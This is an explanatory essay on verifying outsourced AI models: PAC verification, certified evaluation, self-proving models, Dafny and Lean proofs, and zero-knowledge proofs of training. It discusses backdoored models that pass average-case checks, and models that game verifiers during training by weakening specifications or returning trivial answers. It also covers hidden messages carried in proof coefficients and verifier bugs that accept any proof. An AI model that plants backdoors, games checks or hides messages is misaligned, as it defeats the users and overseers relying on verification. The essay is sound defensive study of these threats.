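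Mutreja and Shafer (2023) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that the verifier always needs at least order √d/ε² random examples. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, learning takes 100 million examples and verification at least 100,000. The proof uses d equally likely inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of labels. In one case, every label is a fresh fair coin toss, so no model can have an error below 1/2. In the other, each input has a hidden value that its labels take slightly more than half the time, and the best model has an error of 1/2 − ε. A dishonest prover in the second case can behave as if it were in the first, so the verifier has to distinguish the two cases from its own data. An earlier result in statistics shows that this takes order √d/ε² examples.

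Some classes come close to this limit, such as models that output 1 when a number falls into any of d chosen intervals. In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol for this class, the prover divides the line into about d/ε cells of equal probability and reports how the data are distributed over them. The verifier checks the report with order √d/ε^2.5 examples. Checking a reported distribution over k cells takes only about √k samples, because an uneven distribution produces too many samples in the same cell, and such repeats start to appear after about √k draws. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives a protocol for unions of boxes in several dimensions, which would suit rules that combine income with age.

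For other classes a prover hardly helps. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct one that takes about d examples to learn and, up to a logarithmic factor, just as many to verify. It has about d² possible inputs, and each model labels exactly half of them 0. Suppose that the correct label is always 1 but that some inputs are more common than others. The best model then puts its zeros on the rarest half. To confirm that a proposed half is nearly the rarest, the verifier has to learn so much about the frequencies that it needs order d examples, whatever access the prover has. (This bound applies to protocols whose output must belong to the class.)

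Gur and colleagues show that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power. This does not contradict the √d/ε² bound, because they assume that each input has one fixed label, whereas in the hard cases behind the bound the same input can receive different labels at random. Gur and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the theory becomes trivial unless the honest prover is required to be efficient.

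The efficient protocols for particular classes all depend on the simple structure of those classes, so a bank that buys a large neural network could not use them unchanged. Mutreja and Shafer suggest that it is more realistic to compare such a model with the average result of a specific training algorithm than with the best model in the class. They give a protocol for some algorithms that use the data only through statistical queries, which are requests for the average of some function over the distribution. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) also gives both parties access to the data through statistical queries. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (November 2026) lists the number of samples the verifier needs as an open question. It suggests that a prover could commit to a full data set and attach a short cryptographic argument, which the verifier would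 spot-check with a few fresh samples.

### Checking an evaluation score

A buyer may want to know only a model's score, not whether a better model exists. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) presents protocols for this case. They work for any fixed model, because the verifier treats it as a black box. The trainer claims, for example, that the model is right on 92% of cases. The verifier should accept if the true figure is within a small tolerance of the claim and reject if it is outside a larger one. The difference between the two tolerances is the gap g.

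Couteau and colleagues count samples and evaluations separately. Sampling means collecting an input, while evaluating means running the model on it and judging the output, which may require a human expert. In the simplest version of the protocol, the verifier collects about 1/g² inputs and sends them to the trainer, who evaluates them all and returns the results. The verifier checks that the average result matches the claim, then re-evaluates about 1/g randomly chosen inputs.

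If g = 0.01 and we ignore constants, the verifier collects 10,000 inputs but evaluates only 100, while the trainer evaluates all 10,000. If an evaluation takes an expert ten minutes, the verifier needs about 17 hours of expert time instead of 1,700. To shift the average by 0.01, the trainer would have to falsify at least 100 of the 10,000 results. A random check finds a false result with probability at least 0.01, so 100 checks catch the trainer about 63% of the time and 300 checks about 95%. The constants matter in practice, since the theorem for a more elaborate version of the protocol, with an error probability of one third, requires about 200,000 inputs at this gap.

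The verifier can't reduce the number of inputs any further if they come from a real population. Couteau and colleagues prove that, however long the conversation, the verifier needs about 1/g² inputs unless the score is close to 0 or 1. If a public program generates the inputs, about 1/g calls to it are enough. The trainer can then also do its share of the work once, on inputs derived from a lottery draw held after the model is fixed, and any number of verifiers can check the results. But the certificate covers only the generated data. If generated and real inputs differ by a statistical distance of 0.05, the score on real inputs may differ by up to 0.05.

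Human judges also disagree. If the trainer's judge and the verifier's judge differ by κ on average, the protocol still works as long as g is more than 2κ, but it requires more inputs and evaluations. With g = 0.01 and κ = 0.002, the verifier needs about 28,000 inputs and 280 evaluations, again ignoring constants.

Many other criteria reduce to scores of this kind. To compare the approval rates of two groups of applicants, the bank needs four certified frequencies: each group's share of all applicants, and the share of all applicants who are both in that group and approved. Checking small groups takes more work because they require smaller gaps.

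### Two provers who disagree

The bank could also set two trainers against each other. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) studies a learner who has to choose the better of two models with the help of two provers. Only one prover is honest, and the learner doesn't know which. Debate, a proposal for having AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has a similar structure.

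The motivating example is a researcher who wants to compare two models that predict how proteins interact. Finding the true answer for one protein may require an expensive laboratory experiment. The researcher draws a random sample of proteins and asks both provers for the two models' predictions and the true answers. If the provers agree on everything, the researcher can use their answers, since one of them is honest. If they disagree, the researcher checks one disputed value directly, which takes at most one experiment. The prover who was wrong about it is dishonest, so the researcher relies on the other for everything else.

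This version of the protocol chooses a model whose error is within a fixed amount η of the better one's, and the sample size grows as 1/η². A more demanding version guarantees that the chosen model's error is at most 1 + ε times the smaller of the two errors, even when both are tiny. For this, the learner needs a random sample from the disagreement set, the inputs on which the two models give different answers. This set may be so small that ordinary sampling would never reach it. Canetti and colleagues devise a protocol in which the provers supply the sample and the learner can be sure it has the right distribution. For inputs of n bits that are all equally likely, the learner still makes only one query to the ground truth, and its communication with the provers grows polynomially in n.

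But the provers may have to do exponential work. Canetti and colleagues show that this is unavoidable in general under standard hardness assumptions, even if the provers can read the full description of both models. The learner must also be able to ask for the true answer on an input it chooses, and must know more about the distribution than it can learn from samples. A bank would struggle to meet these conditions, since it can't find out whether an invented applicant would have repaid a loan.

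### Why a backdoored model passes

Suppose that Snoogle delivers a model h̃ that differs from an honest model h only on inputs that carry a trigger, and that an input drawn from D carries one with probability 2^−100. Then

|L(h̃) − L(h)| ≤ Pr[h̃(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ 2^−100,

which is about 8 × 10^−31. If h is comfortably ε-good, so is h̃. Snoogle's claim about its model is true, and it can follow the protocol honestly from beginning to end. Soundness protects the bank only against false claims, so a sound protocol can accept this model. In practice it will, because a verifier who ran both models on a million random cases would see them differ with probability less than 10^−24.

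If the bank chose a much smaller ε, such as 2^−100, it would need about 2^200 cases, or 10^60, to measure the error that precisely by ordinary sampling. Two competing provers don't remove this obstacle if the bank can learn the right answers only from random labelled cases. Canetti and colleagues prove that a learner in that position needs at least 1/η cases to achieve an error margin of η, or 2^100 here.

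The underlying problem is that the guarantee is an average over D, and the attacker does not draw inputs from D. Profile-cleaned applications almost never occur under D, but Snoogle can have them submitted whenever it wants.

Measuring robustness instead of accuracy has the same difficulty. Couteau and colleagues show how to certify how often a random small change to an input alters the model's answer, but state that this does not cover every permitted change. A generator built without the key to the random Fourier features backdoor would almost never produce the change that activates it. If the bank knew the key, it could add that key to a handful of applications and see the decisions flip, without any protocol.

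PAC verification lets the bank be confident, as a test set could not, that the trainer has not sold it a model much worse than the best in the class, whether through fraud, bad data or an unlucky training run. The bank does not need to trust the trainer or know the training algorithm. The guarantee also limits sabotage that affects ordinary customers. If the bank certifies that the average error is at most 5%, anything the trainer has hidden in the model can cause wrong decisions on at most 5% of the applications that arrive from D. A crude backdoor whose trigger appears in one application in twenty would raise the error and might lead the bank to reject the model.

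Some protocols also restrict what a trainer can hide. A union of five income intervals is too simple to contain a signature check, so a protocol that outputs only such models excludes that backdoor. In the Fourier-sparse protocol, the verifier builds the final model itself from coefficients it has measured. But these restrictions depend on the models being simple, and a network large enough to be worth outsourcing can usually contain a signature check.

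### Could a protocol cover every input?

A worst-case version would replace the average with a claim about every input, for instance that no small change to any application in a given set flips the decision. A computer could check this claim for a fixed network by going through the inputs one at a time, which takes a very long time but little memory. Any claim that can be checked with so little memory has an interactive proof, by the theorem IP = PSPACE. The verifier is efficient, but for a general network the known provers would need time exponential in the length of the input. Many honest trainers also couldn't prove the claim, because ordinary networks have adversarial examples that make it false.

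Suppose a protocol lets an honest trainer, using only the finished model, the training data and a reasonable amount of computing, convince the bank that a model has no backdoor. Snoogle can run the same procedure on its backdoored random Fourier features network. Together with the verifier, this procedure forms an efficient test that reads the weights, and the 2022 theorem implies that such a test gives almost the same results for honest and backdoored networks. If the protocol accepts honest models, it also accepts Snoogle's. An honest prover would therefore need far more computing power than the theorem allows for, or evidence about the training that Snoogle could not imitate.

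Refereed learning comes closest to a worst-case guarantee. Suppose one of two models is always right and the other is wrong only on triggered inputs, which have probability 2^−100. The demanding version of the protocol must choose a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times the smaller error. Here the smaller error is zero, so the protocol must choose the clean model, except with a small probability of failure. But the two models disagree only on triggered inputs, and if the trigger is a digital signature, an honest prover without the key would have to forge signatures to find them. The guarantee is also little help if the clean model makes ordinary mistakes. If it errs on 10% of inputs, an extra 2^−100 changes the ratio of the two errors by less than one part in 10^29, and the protocol may choose either model.

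The bank could ask for a proof that each decision is correct, which self-proving models provide, instead of relying on averages. This requires defining a correct decision in a way that a verifier can check.

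## Training models to prove each answer correct

A certificate of average accuracy doesn't show a user whether to rely on a particular answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed training "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is correct. The paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, opens with a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but he can't tell from that whether 42 is right. An explanation from the model may not settle it either, since a model can produce an argument for a wrong answer.

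### Guarantees for the verifier and for the model

The definition starts from a function F\* that gives the one correct answer F\*(x) to each input x. Someone designs a verifier V for F\* by hand and proves that it is complete and sound for every x. V receives x and a claimed answer y. Completeness is perfect, meaning that an honest prover always convinces V of F\*(x). V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the soundness error.

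V should also need less computation than the honest prover, because otherwise the user could work out the answer without the model.

Completeness and soundness don't depend on the trained model. The model's own performance is a separate quantity, which Amit and colleagues call verifiability:

ver(θ) = Pr[V accepts the model's answer y to x],

where θ stands for the model's weights and x is a random input from a distribution μ. A model is β-self-proving if its verifiability is at least β. This guarantee holds only on average, since no training method can ensure that a network finds a proof for every input. With β = 0.9, the user gets an accepted answer to about nine in ten typical questions and a rejection for the rest.

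High verifiability implies high accuracy. V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so a β-self-proving model must be right with probability at least β − s. But a user doesn't need to know β to rely on an accepted answer. If the model has low verifiability, V often rejects its answers, which wastes the user's time but doesn't mislead them.

### The greatest common divisor of 212 and 159

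The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. In the proof system that Amit and colleagues use, the prover sends the claimed answer y with two whole numbers, z₀ and z₁, which may be negative. The verifier accepts if

1. y divides both 212 and 159, and
2. y = 212z₀ + 159z₁.

An honest prover sends 53 with the coefficients 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 212 = 4 × 53, that 159 = 3 × 53, and that 53 = 212 − 159.

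These checks are enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every integer combination of them, including y. So no common divisor can be larger than y, which is itself a common divisor. The verifier uses no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer, so s = 0. It needs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions.

Suppose that Snoogle trained the model and planted a backdoor that makes it answer 1 for this pair. This answer passes the first check, since 1 divides every integer. But 212z₀ + 159z₁ equals 53 × (4z₀ + 3z₁), a multiple of 53, so it can't equal 1 and the verifier will reject the answer whatever coefficients the model sends. An answer of 106 would fail the first check, because 106 does not divide 159.

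### Why the model's inner workings don't matter

The argument about 212 and 159 did not depend on any facts about the model. Soundness holds against every prover, including a network with a signature check in its weights or a secret direction in its first layer. The undetectability theorems are no obstacle, because the verifier only has to check whether one answer is right, not whether the model is backdoored. Rare triggers don't help the attacker, since the guarantee holds for each input separately, including inputs the attacker picked.

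The user has to run the verifier on a machine they trust, keep its coin tosses secret until it sends them, and check every answer they rely on. If the verifier has soundness error s and the user runs it q times, counting retries, the chance that it accepts any wrong answer is at most q × s. With a soundness error of 2^−40, this bound is about one in a million for a million runs.

Snoogle could still use a backdoor to make the model fail to produce a valid proof on any input that carries a trigger. If triggers have probability 2^−100 under μ, this would lower the verifiability by at most 2^−100. A user who needed the answer at once might suffer harm, but the user would see the failure and could turn to another model or do the computation some other way.

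A backdoor can also determine which of several correct answers a model gives. Amit and colleagues extend their definition to tasks with several correct answers and to tasks where an approximate answer is enough. In one of their examples, a model counts the primes up to a given number below a billion. If the verifier accepts any count within 1,000 of the true one, Snoogle can choose whichever acceptable count suits it. In another example, a model generates large primes for cryptography and proves that they are prime. Cryptographers know how to construct primes with a hidden weakness that helps their maker break the resulting encryption, and a proof of primality would not rule out such primes.

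Even when only one answer is right, it may have several proofs. Since 53 also equals 3 × 159 − 2 × 212, a model could use its choice of coefficients to send a hidden message to anyone who sees the transcript. The user can prevent this by discarding the proof once the verifier has checked it.

### Two training methods

Language models generate text in small units called tokens, and assign a probability to each possible next token. Ordinary training follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights most improves the result. The verifier is an arbitrary program that returns only "accept" or "reject", so the trainer can't compute a gradient through it. Amit and colleagues give two ways to train the model without doing so.

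Transcript Learning trains a model to imitate successful conversations. The trainer collects transcripts in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. For each transcript, it computes the probability that the model would have produced each of the prover's tokens, given everything before it. It then changes the weights to raise the logarithms of these probabilities, and scales the change by their product, which is the model's chance of reproducing all the prover's messages exactly. On average, this update is the gradient of the agreement A(θ), the probability that the model's messages match the honest prover's. The verifier accepts whenever they match, so raising the agreement raises a lower bound on the verifiability.

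Many known proof systems have an honest prover that runs in polynomial time, so the trainer can run it to generate the transcripts. In other cases, the trainer may be able to choose a solution first and then construct a problem that it solves. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such problems may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of a general skill.

Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback (RLVF) needs no honest transcripts. The model answers a question, the training program simulates the verifier, and the weights change only if the verifier accepts. The average update is the gradient of the model's verifiability. However, a model that never convinces the verifier learns nothing, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with Transcript Learning and switching to RLVF once the model sometimes succeeds.

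They also prove that Transcript Learning reaches any desired verifiability 1 − ε, under four assumptions:

- The agreement A(θ) is a concave function of the weights, so gradient steps can't get stuck on a lower peak.
- The gradient of the log-probability of a token never has length greater than B₁.
- Some setting of the weights, with length less than B₂, reaches an agreement of at least 1 − ε/2.
- The prover sends at most C tokens in total.

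The expected verifiability is then at least 1 − ε after

N ≥ 4C²B₁²B₂² / ε²

training examples. The proof applies a standard result on gradient ascent, by which the agreement falls short of the best achievable by at most CB₁B₂/√N. For this N, the shortfall is at most ε/2. Halving the length of the proofs cuts the number of examples by a factor of four, so short proofs are valuable for training as well as for checking.

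Amit and colleagues acknowledge that concavity does not hold for neural networks in general, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success for the models people use. The third assumption is also strict. If the honest prover chose at random between two equally good proofs, no model could match it more than half the time, even one that always convinced the verifier. RLVF has no comparable theorem yet.

### What the small experiment found

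Amit and colleagues tested both methods on the GCD. They trained a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, with only 6.3 million weights. The inputs were pairs of numbers up to 10,000, drawn so that small numbers came up often. Transcript Learning ran for 100,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, and the test used 1,000 pairs the model had not seen.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
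|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with annotations | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave the right answer but no valid proof for more than a third of the pairs. A user who followed the protocol would have rejected those answers. RLVF narrowed the gap between correct and proven answers, but it took four million steps and over a month on one GPU.

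Annotations worked much better. The standard way to find the coefficients is Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by another and keeps the remainder. For 46 and 39, the remainders are 7, 4, 3 and 1, and the algorithm ends with 1 = 13 × 39 − 11 × 46. In annotated training, the model writes out the first few steps before it gives the coefficients, and a simple program removes these steps before the proof goes to the verifier. However many steps the annotations covered, the trained model could prove answers for more pairs than Euclid's algorithm can solve in that many steps, so it wasn't merely copying them.

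The experiment shows only that a network can learn to prove its answers, since nobody needs a neural network to compute the GCD of two small numbers. The method also requires a separate model for each task. *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture by one of the paper's co-authors (Paradise, 2026), lists as an open problem whether one model could learn to satisfy many verifiers.

Developers now widely use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train language models on mathematics and other tasks whose answers a program can check. Paradise traces this work back to RLVF, but he remarks that its verifiers "have rarely been provably sound". Training against an unsound verifier can make a model worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of learning from a fixed, imperfect verifier and derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls.

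### Programs with machine-checked proofs

Program verification offers demanding tasks with a verifier designed to be sound. Dafny, for example, is a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks a program against a specification. The specification consists of preconditions, which the input is assumed to meet, and postconditions, which the output must meet. The verifier turns these into logical statements called proof obligations, and an automatic solver tries to prove each one. The solver usually needs hints, such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true on every pass through a loop.

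Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that looks for a value x in a list and returns a position i. Positions count from 0, and the specification has three postconditions:

- i is between 0 and the length of the list.
- If i is less than the length, the entry at position i is x.
- No entry before position i is x.

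The program checks the list in order, and the main loop invariant is that no entry checked so far is x. In the terms of self-proving models, the specification is the question, the program is the answer, and the hints are the proof.

The three postconditions require i to be the first position where x occurs, or the length of the list if x doesn't occur. If a backdoored model wrote a program that returned some other position for a single secret list, the proof would fail, even though no realistic number of random tests would find that list. Once the program has passed, the user can run it without consulting the model again.

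Ma and colleagues trained open-weight Qwen models with 1.7 billion to 35 billion weights, the largest more than 5,000 times the size of the GCD model. Each model has up to 20 turns to revise its program using the verifier's error messages. If the reward depended only on passing, the model would learn nothing from a group of attempts that all failed, so Ma and colleagues reward it for the weighted share of proof obligations it meets.

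A model can cheat to get a program through the verifier, either by weakening the specification or by adding an assumption that the solver accepts without proof. To guard against this, an automatic audit compares the returned specification with the original and looks for such assumptions. A program that fails the audit scores lower than a partial attempt that doesn't cheat.

The largest model had to write both program and proof for unseen tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of mostly textbook-style programs. Training raised its success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%, compared with only 71.0% when the reward was a simple pass or fail. On SWE-Proof, whose specifications describe fixes to real Python projects, the rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. These figures are slightly inflated because Ma and colleagues report the version of the model that did best on the test tasks. In the same set-up, Anthropic's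 Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6% on DafnyBench and 97.3% on SWE-Proof. Training also raised the model's success rate on tasks in Rust, which this training did not include, from 17.2% to 36.6%.

In SWE-Proof, the proof covers a separate program that captures the behaviour a fix should have. Ma and colleagues also asked the model to repair the project's real code, and they checked the repair with hidden tests. At best, 88.1% of attempts included a fully verified program, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the tests. The verifier did not check the repair, so the proof would not rule out a backdoor in it.

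Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof assistant Lean, sees formal specifications as a defence against exactly this kind of attacker. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that someone who poisons a model's training data could insert subtle flaws into all the software it writes, and could design them to evade known tests. A specification defines correctness independently of the model. He reports that Claude, with little human guidance, translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that

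decompress(compress(data)) = data

for all data smaller than a gigabyte, at every compression level.

### When the specification is incomplete

An attacker can exploit whatever a theorem leaves out, so De Moura's statement that "A proof cannot be gamed" is true only of the theorem that has been proved. Taken alone, the equation for zlib would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, which would compress nothing. It also restricts the decompressor only on files that the compressor produces, so it allows the decompressor to do anything with any other file, including one crafted by an attacker.

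The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this library using Claude, which ran automated attack tools on the code for a night. The tools made about 105 million trials with malformed inputs and found no memory errors in the verified program. But a malicious 156-byte archive could crash the library, because the part that reads archives used a file size written in the archive without checking it. Nobody had proved anything about that part. The tools also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on.

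*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes the two ways a formal specification can depart from what people meant. It can be unsound, meaning that a wrong program can satisfy it, or incomplete, meaning that a correct program may fail to satisfy it. A specification that leaves out a requirement is unsound in this sense, although in everyday speech it would usually be called incomplete. An attacker wants the specification to be unsound.

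Models can learn to exploit such gaps during training even when nobody intends them to. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write Dafny programs for competition problems. Its average reward on unseen problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, but Tan looked at some of the programs and found that several did not solve the problem. In a cowbell-packing problem, the only postcondition was that the result must be at least zero, and the model had learned to return 0. In a farm-area problem, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the program called it. Tan inspected only five problems closely, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. He then removed weak, leaky and trivial tasks, keeping 1,149 of 2,334. On the remaining tasks, a larger model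 that could revise its attempts improved from 9.7% to 31.1%.

A dishonest trainer could exploit the same gap more subtly. Suppose the specification for the cowbell problem still requires only a result of at least zero. Snoogle's model could write a program that solves the problem properly unless the input contains a valid digital signature, in which case it returns whatever non-negative number Snoogle chose. This program meets the specification on every input, so a valid proof of that exists and the verifier would accept it. Someone who read the program might notice the signature check, but the proof would not alert them to it.

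Even careful authors write specifications with gaps. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that 16 postconditions in CLEVER, a published benchmark for verified programming, were too weak. In the same paper, a language model wrote specifications for 188 tasks, and 169 of them were judged correct or defensible. Testing the specifications on random inputs exposed errors in two that another language model had approved. In *VeriContest* (2026), another benchmark, at least two experts review each task, and the specification is also tested on wrong outputs, which it should reject.

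These checks work well against accidental gaps but are weaker against an attacker who writes the specification. The attacker can leave a gap that only a secret input reaches, and a sample of test cases will almost certainly miss it. The risk is greatest when one untrusted model writes the specification, the program and the proof. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tested this arrangement on 400 problems in four programming languages and found failures that the verifier alone would miss, because a program can satisfy a specification that doesn't match the request. The user should therefore write the specification, or at least understand and approve every line.

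Specifying correctness is easier if the user can write a slow program that is obviously correct. De Moura suggests using that program as the specification and asking the model for a faster one, with a proof that the two always give the same output. If the slow program returns exactly one output for each input, a backdoor cannot change the faster program's output, but it may still change other aspects of its behaviour. De Moura gives the example of an encryption library whose running time depends on the secret key, so an attacker who measures the time can learn about the key. The library's outputs are all correct, so only a separate requirement on timing would rule out the leak.

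The verifier's code can also have gaps, because a soundness proof covers the algorithm and not the implementation that the user runs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes a bug that it found, with the help of GPT-5.6, in Lean's text-handling code. Two ways of evaluating the same expression gave different results, and from this contradiction Lean would accept a proof of anything. The bug was outside the kernel, the small core that checks each step of a proof, and a user could have spotted the problem by listing the proof's assumptions. But release notes from Lean (2026) describe a kernel bug, fixed in July, that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. An independently written checker did not have this bug, so checking a proof with two programs gives more protection, though an attacker may know a separate bug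 in each.

The bank cannot use these methods for its loans because it cannot specify what counts as a good lending decision. But it can specify how the model should be trained and ask Snoogle to prove that the delivered weights came from that training.

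## Proving with cryptography that training was done as declared

A proof of training would stop Snoogle from planting many backdoors. A well-hidden backdoor leaves the finished network looking honestly trained, but Snoogle usually has to depart from the declared computation to plant one, and then it can't produce the proof. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, contrasts this kind of prevention with methods that clean a model afterwards. In the notes' outline, an honest party supplies the training randomness, and the trainer returns a SNARK proving that it trained the model honestly.

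The declared training algorithm has no step that attaches the signature backdoor's signature-checking circuit, so the altered network is not its output. If the proof system is sound, Snoogle cannot feasibly prove otherwise. The bank still has to worry about any data and randomness that Snoogle chooses, since the proof takes these as given.

### The statement to prove

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined the statement that most later systems prove. The trainer publishes one commitment to a data set and another to a model. It then proves that it knows a data set D and a model M such that:

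- D matches the data commitment,
- M matches the model commitment, and
- the declared algorithm, run on D, produces M.

The verifier receives the commitments, the proof and a specification of the algorithm, including the architecture, the number of steps, the learning rate and the batch size. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents a zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees and would suit loan records.

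The model commitment ties the proof to the model the bank uses. If Snoogle hands over the weights, the bank can check them against the commitment. If Snoogle keeps the model on its own servers, it has to prove for each answer that the committed model produced it. Otherwise it could train one model honestly and answer with another.

The data commitment lets the bank ask questions later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the ZkAudit system, in which the trainer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. An auditor can then request the value of any function of the data and weights, with a proof that the value is correct. For example, the bank could learn how many records came from a certain supplier without seeing the records.

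### One training step as equations

Training a neural network means repeating one step thousands of times. The trainer runs the network on a batch of examples (the forward pass), works out how each weight affects the error (the backward pass), and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error (the update). The usual proof systems handle only addition and multiplication of whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the trainer has to express the whole step as equations in those operations, called arithmetic constraints.

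Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y as w × x. The weight is currently 2, the batch is one example with x = 3 and y = 5, and the learning rate, which sets the size of the update, is 0.1. To reduce half the squared error, the trainer computes:

| Stage | Constraint | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | p = w × x | 6 = 2 × 3 |
| Forward pass | e = p − y | 1 = 6 − 5 |
| Backward pass | g = e × x | 3 = 1 × 3 |
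| Update | w′ = w − 0.1 × g | 1.7 = 2 − 0.3 |

In a real network these letters stand for large matrices, and there are many layers, but the proof has the same structure:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data set and the starting weights.
2. In each step, it commits to the intermediate values and the new weights.
3. It proves that these values satisfy the constraints, and that the batch contains the records that the declared order prescribes.
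4. The verifier checks that each step starts from the weights that the previous step ended with.

Without the last check, Snoogle could prove that it carried out 10,000 steps honestly and still replace the weights between two of them. A complete set of constraints prevents this. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a trainer that swaps in a forbidden record, skips or reorders an update, or changes a setting will violate a constraint, except with negligible probability.

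A large matrix product can involve billions of multiplications, far too many to prove one by one. Most systems for neural networks use the sumcheck protocol instead. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of zeros and ones, while evaluating the polynomial at only one random point. For example, if the polynomial is g(a, b) = 3a + 2b + ab, its four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the trainer claims a sum of 11.

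1. The trainer adds up over b alone and sends the result, 7a + 2. At a = 0 and a = 1 this equals 2 and 9, which add up to 11 as they should. The verifier picks a random a, say 5, where the expression equals 37.
2. The trainer sends g(5, b) = 15 + 7b. At b = 0 and b = 1 this equals 15 and 22, which add up to 37. The verifier picks a random b, say 4, where the expression equals 43.
3. The verifier computes g(5, 4), gets 43, and accepts.

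A trainer that falsely claims 12 has to start with a different expression, such as 8a + 2. This matches the true expression only at a = 0, so when the verifier picks a random value for a, the trainer is almost certainly left with another false claim, which the final evaluation exposes. Real systems pick the random values from about 2^255 possibilities.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind, and so is a random linear combination of all the entries. One sumcheck can therefore check the entire product, much as Freivalds' check does. The final evaluation depends on weights hidden from the verifier, so the trainer supplies the value and proves it using a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove what a committed polynomial equals at a given point.

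### Rounding and non-linear functions

Training involves fractions, which the trainer has to store as whole numbers at a fixed scale. At a scale of 100, the numbers 0.37 and 0.58 become 37 and 58. Their product, 2,146, is at a scale of 10,000, so the trainer has to divide it by 100 and drop the remainder. It supplies the quotient and the remainder and proves that

2,146 = 100 × 21 + 46.

But a quotient of 30 and a remainder of −854 would also satisfy this equation, so the trainer must also prove that the remainder lies between 0 and 99. This is awkward because arithmetic modulo a prime has no built-in "less than" comparison. One method is to write the remainder in binary and prove that every digit is 0 or 1, which adds a constraint for each digit. Garg and colleagues point out that the trainer has to restore the precision like this after every multiplication.

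Activation functions cause similar trouble. A ReLU unit turns its input z into an output a, which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In the backward pass, it lets the gradient through only if z was positive. No fixed formula of additions and multiplications does this efficiently. In Sun, Bai and colleagues' *zkDL* (2023), the trainer therefore supplies two extra values for each unit, the magnitude m of z and a bit s that is 1 if z is positive. Three equations then connect everything:

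- z = m(2s − 1)
- a = ms
- outgoing gradient = incoming gradient × s

If z = −3, then m = 3 and s = 0, so the unit outputs 0 and blocks the gradient. The trainer needs a range check here too, because m = −3 and s = 1 would satisfy the first equation and make the unit output −3. The verifier can test all three equations at once by multiplying each by a random number and adding the results.

Language models also use softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities using exponentials. The trainer can prove that an exponential is correct by showing that its input and output appear together in a public table. To keep the tables small, the trainer splits the input into digits. For example, e^−347 is the product of e^−300, e^−40 and e^−7, so three tables of ten entries can replace one table of a thousand. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses five tables of 65,536 entries each,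 where a single table would need 2^80 entries.

A lookup argument checks many table entries together. Suppose the table contains 1, 4 and 9, and the trainer has used 4 twice and 9 once. The verifier picks a random β, and the trainer proves that the sum of 1/(β + v) over the values v it used equals

2/(β + 4) + 1/(β + 9).

If the trainer had used 5, the first sum would include 1/(β + 5), which no combination of table entries can match except for a few unlucky choices of β.

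### Keeping the final proof short

If the trainer proved each step separately, the bank would have to check thousands of proofs. Recursion reduces them to one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can prove that it checked the previous step's proof. The proof for step 2 covers that step's update and the existence of a valid proof for step 1. The proof for step 3 does the same for step 3 and the proof for step 2, and so on. The bank checks only the last proof, which covers the whole run.

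This adds work for the trainer, who must encode the verifier's own work as constraints and prove it again in every step. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) designed Kaizen to reduce this overhead, and report in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* that it is 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs. The trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, and neither the size of the proof nor the time to check it depends on that number.

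Sun and colleagues shorten the proof in another way. Once the trainer has committed to the extra values for every ReLU unit, it no longer has to prove the layers and steps in the order it computed them. It can stack N matrix products of the same shape into one large table and prove them together, and the proof grows only with the logarithm of N.

### What it costs to prove the training itself

| System | Model | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
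|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | About 70 minutes for the whole run |
| zkDL, 2023 | Network with 8 layers | 10 million | Under 1 second per update |
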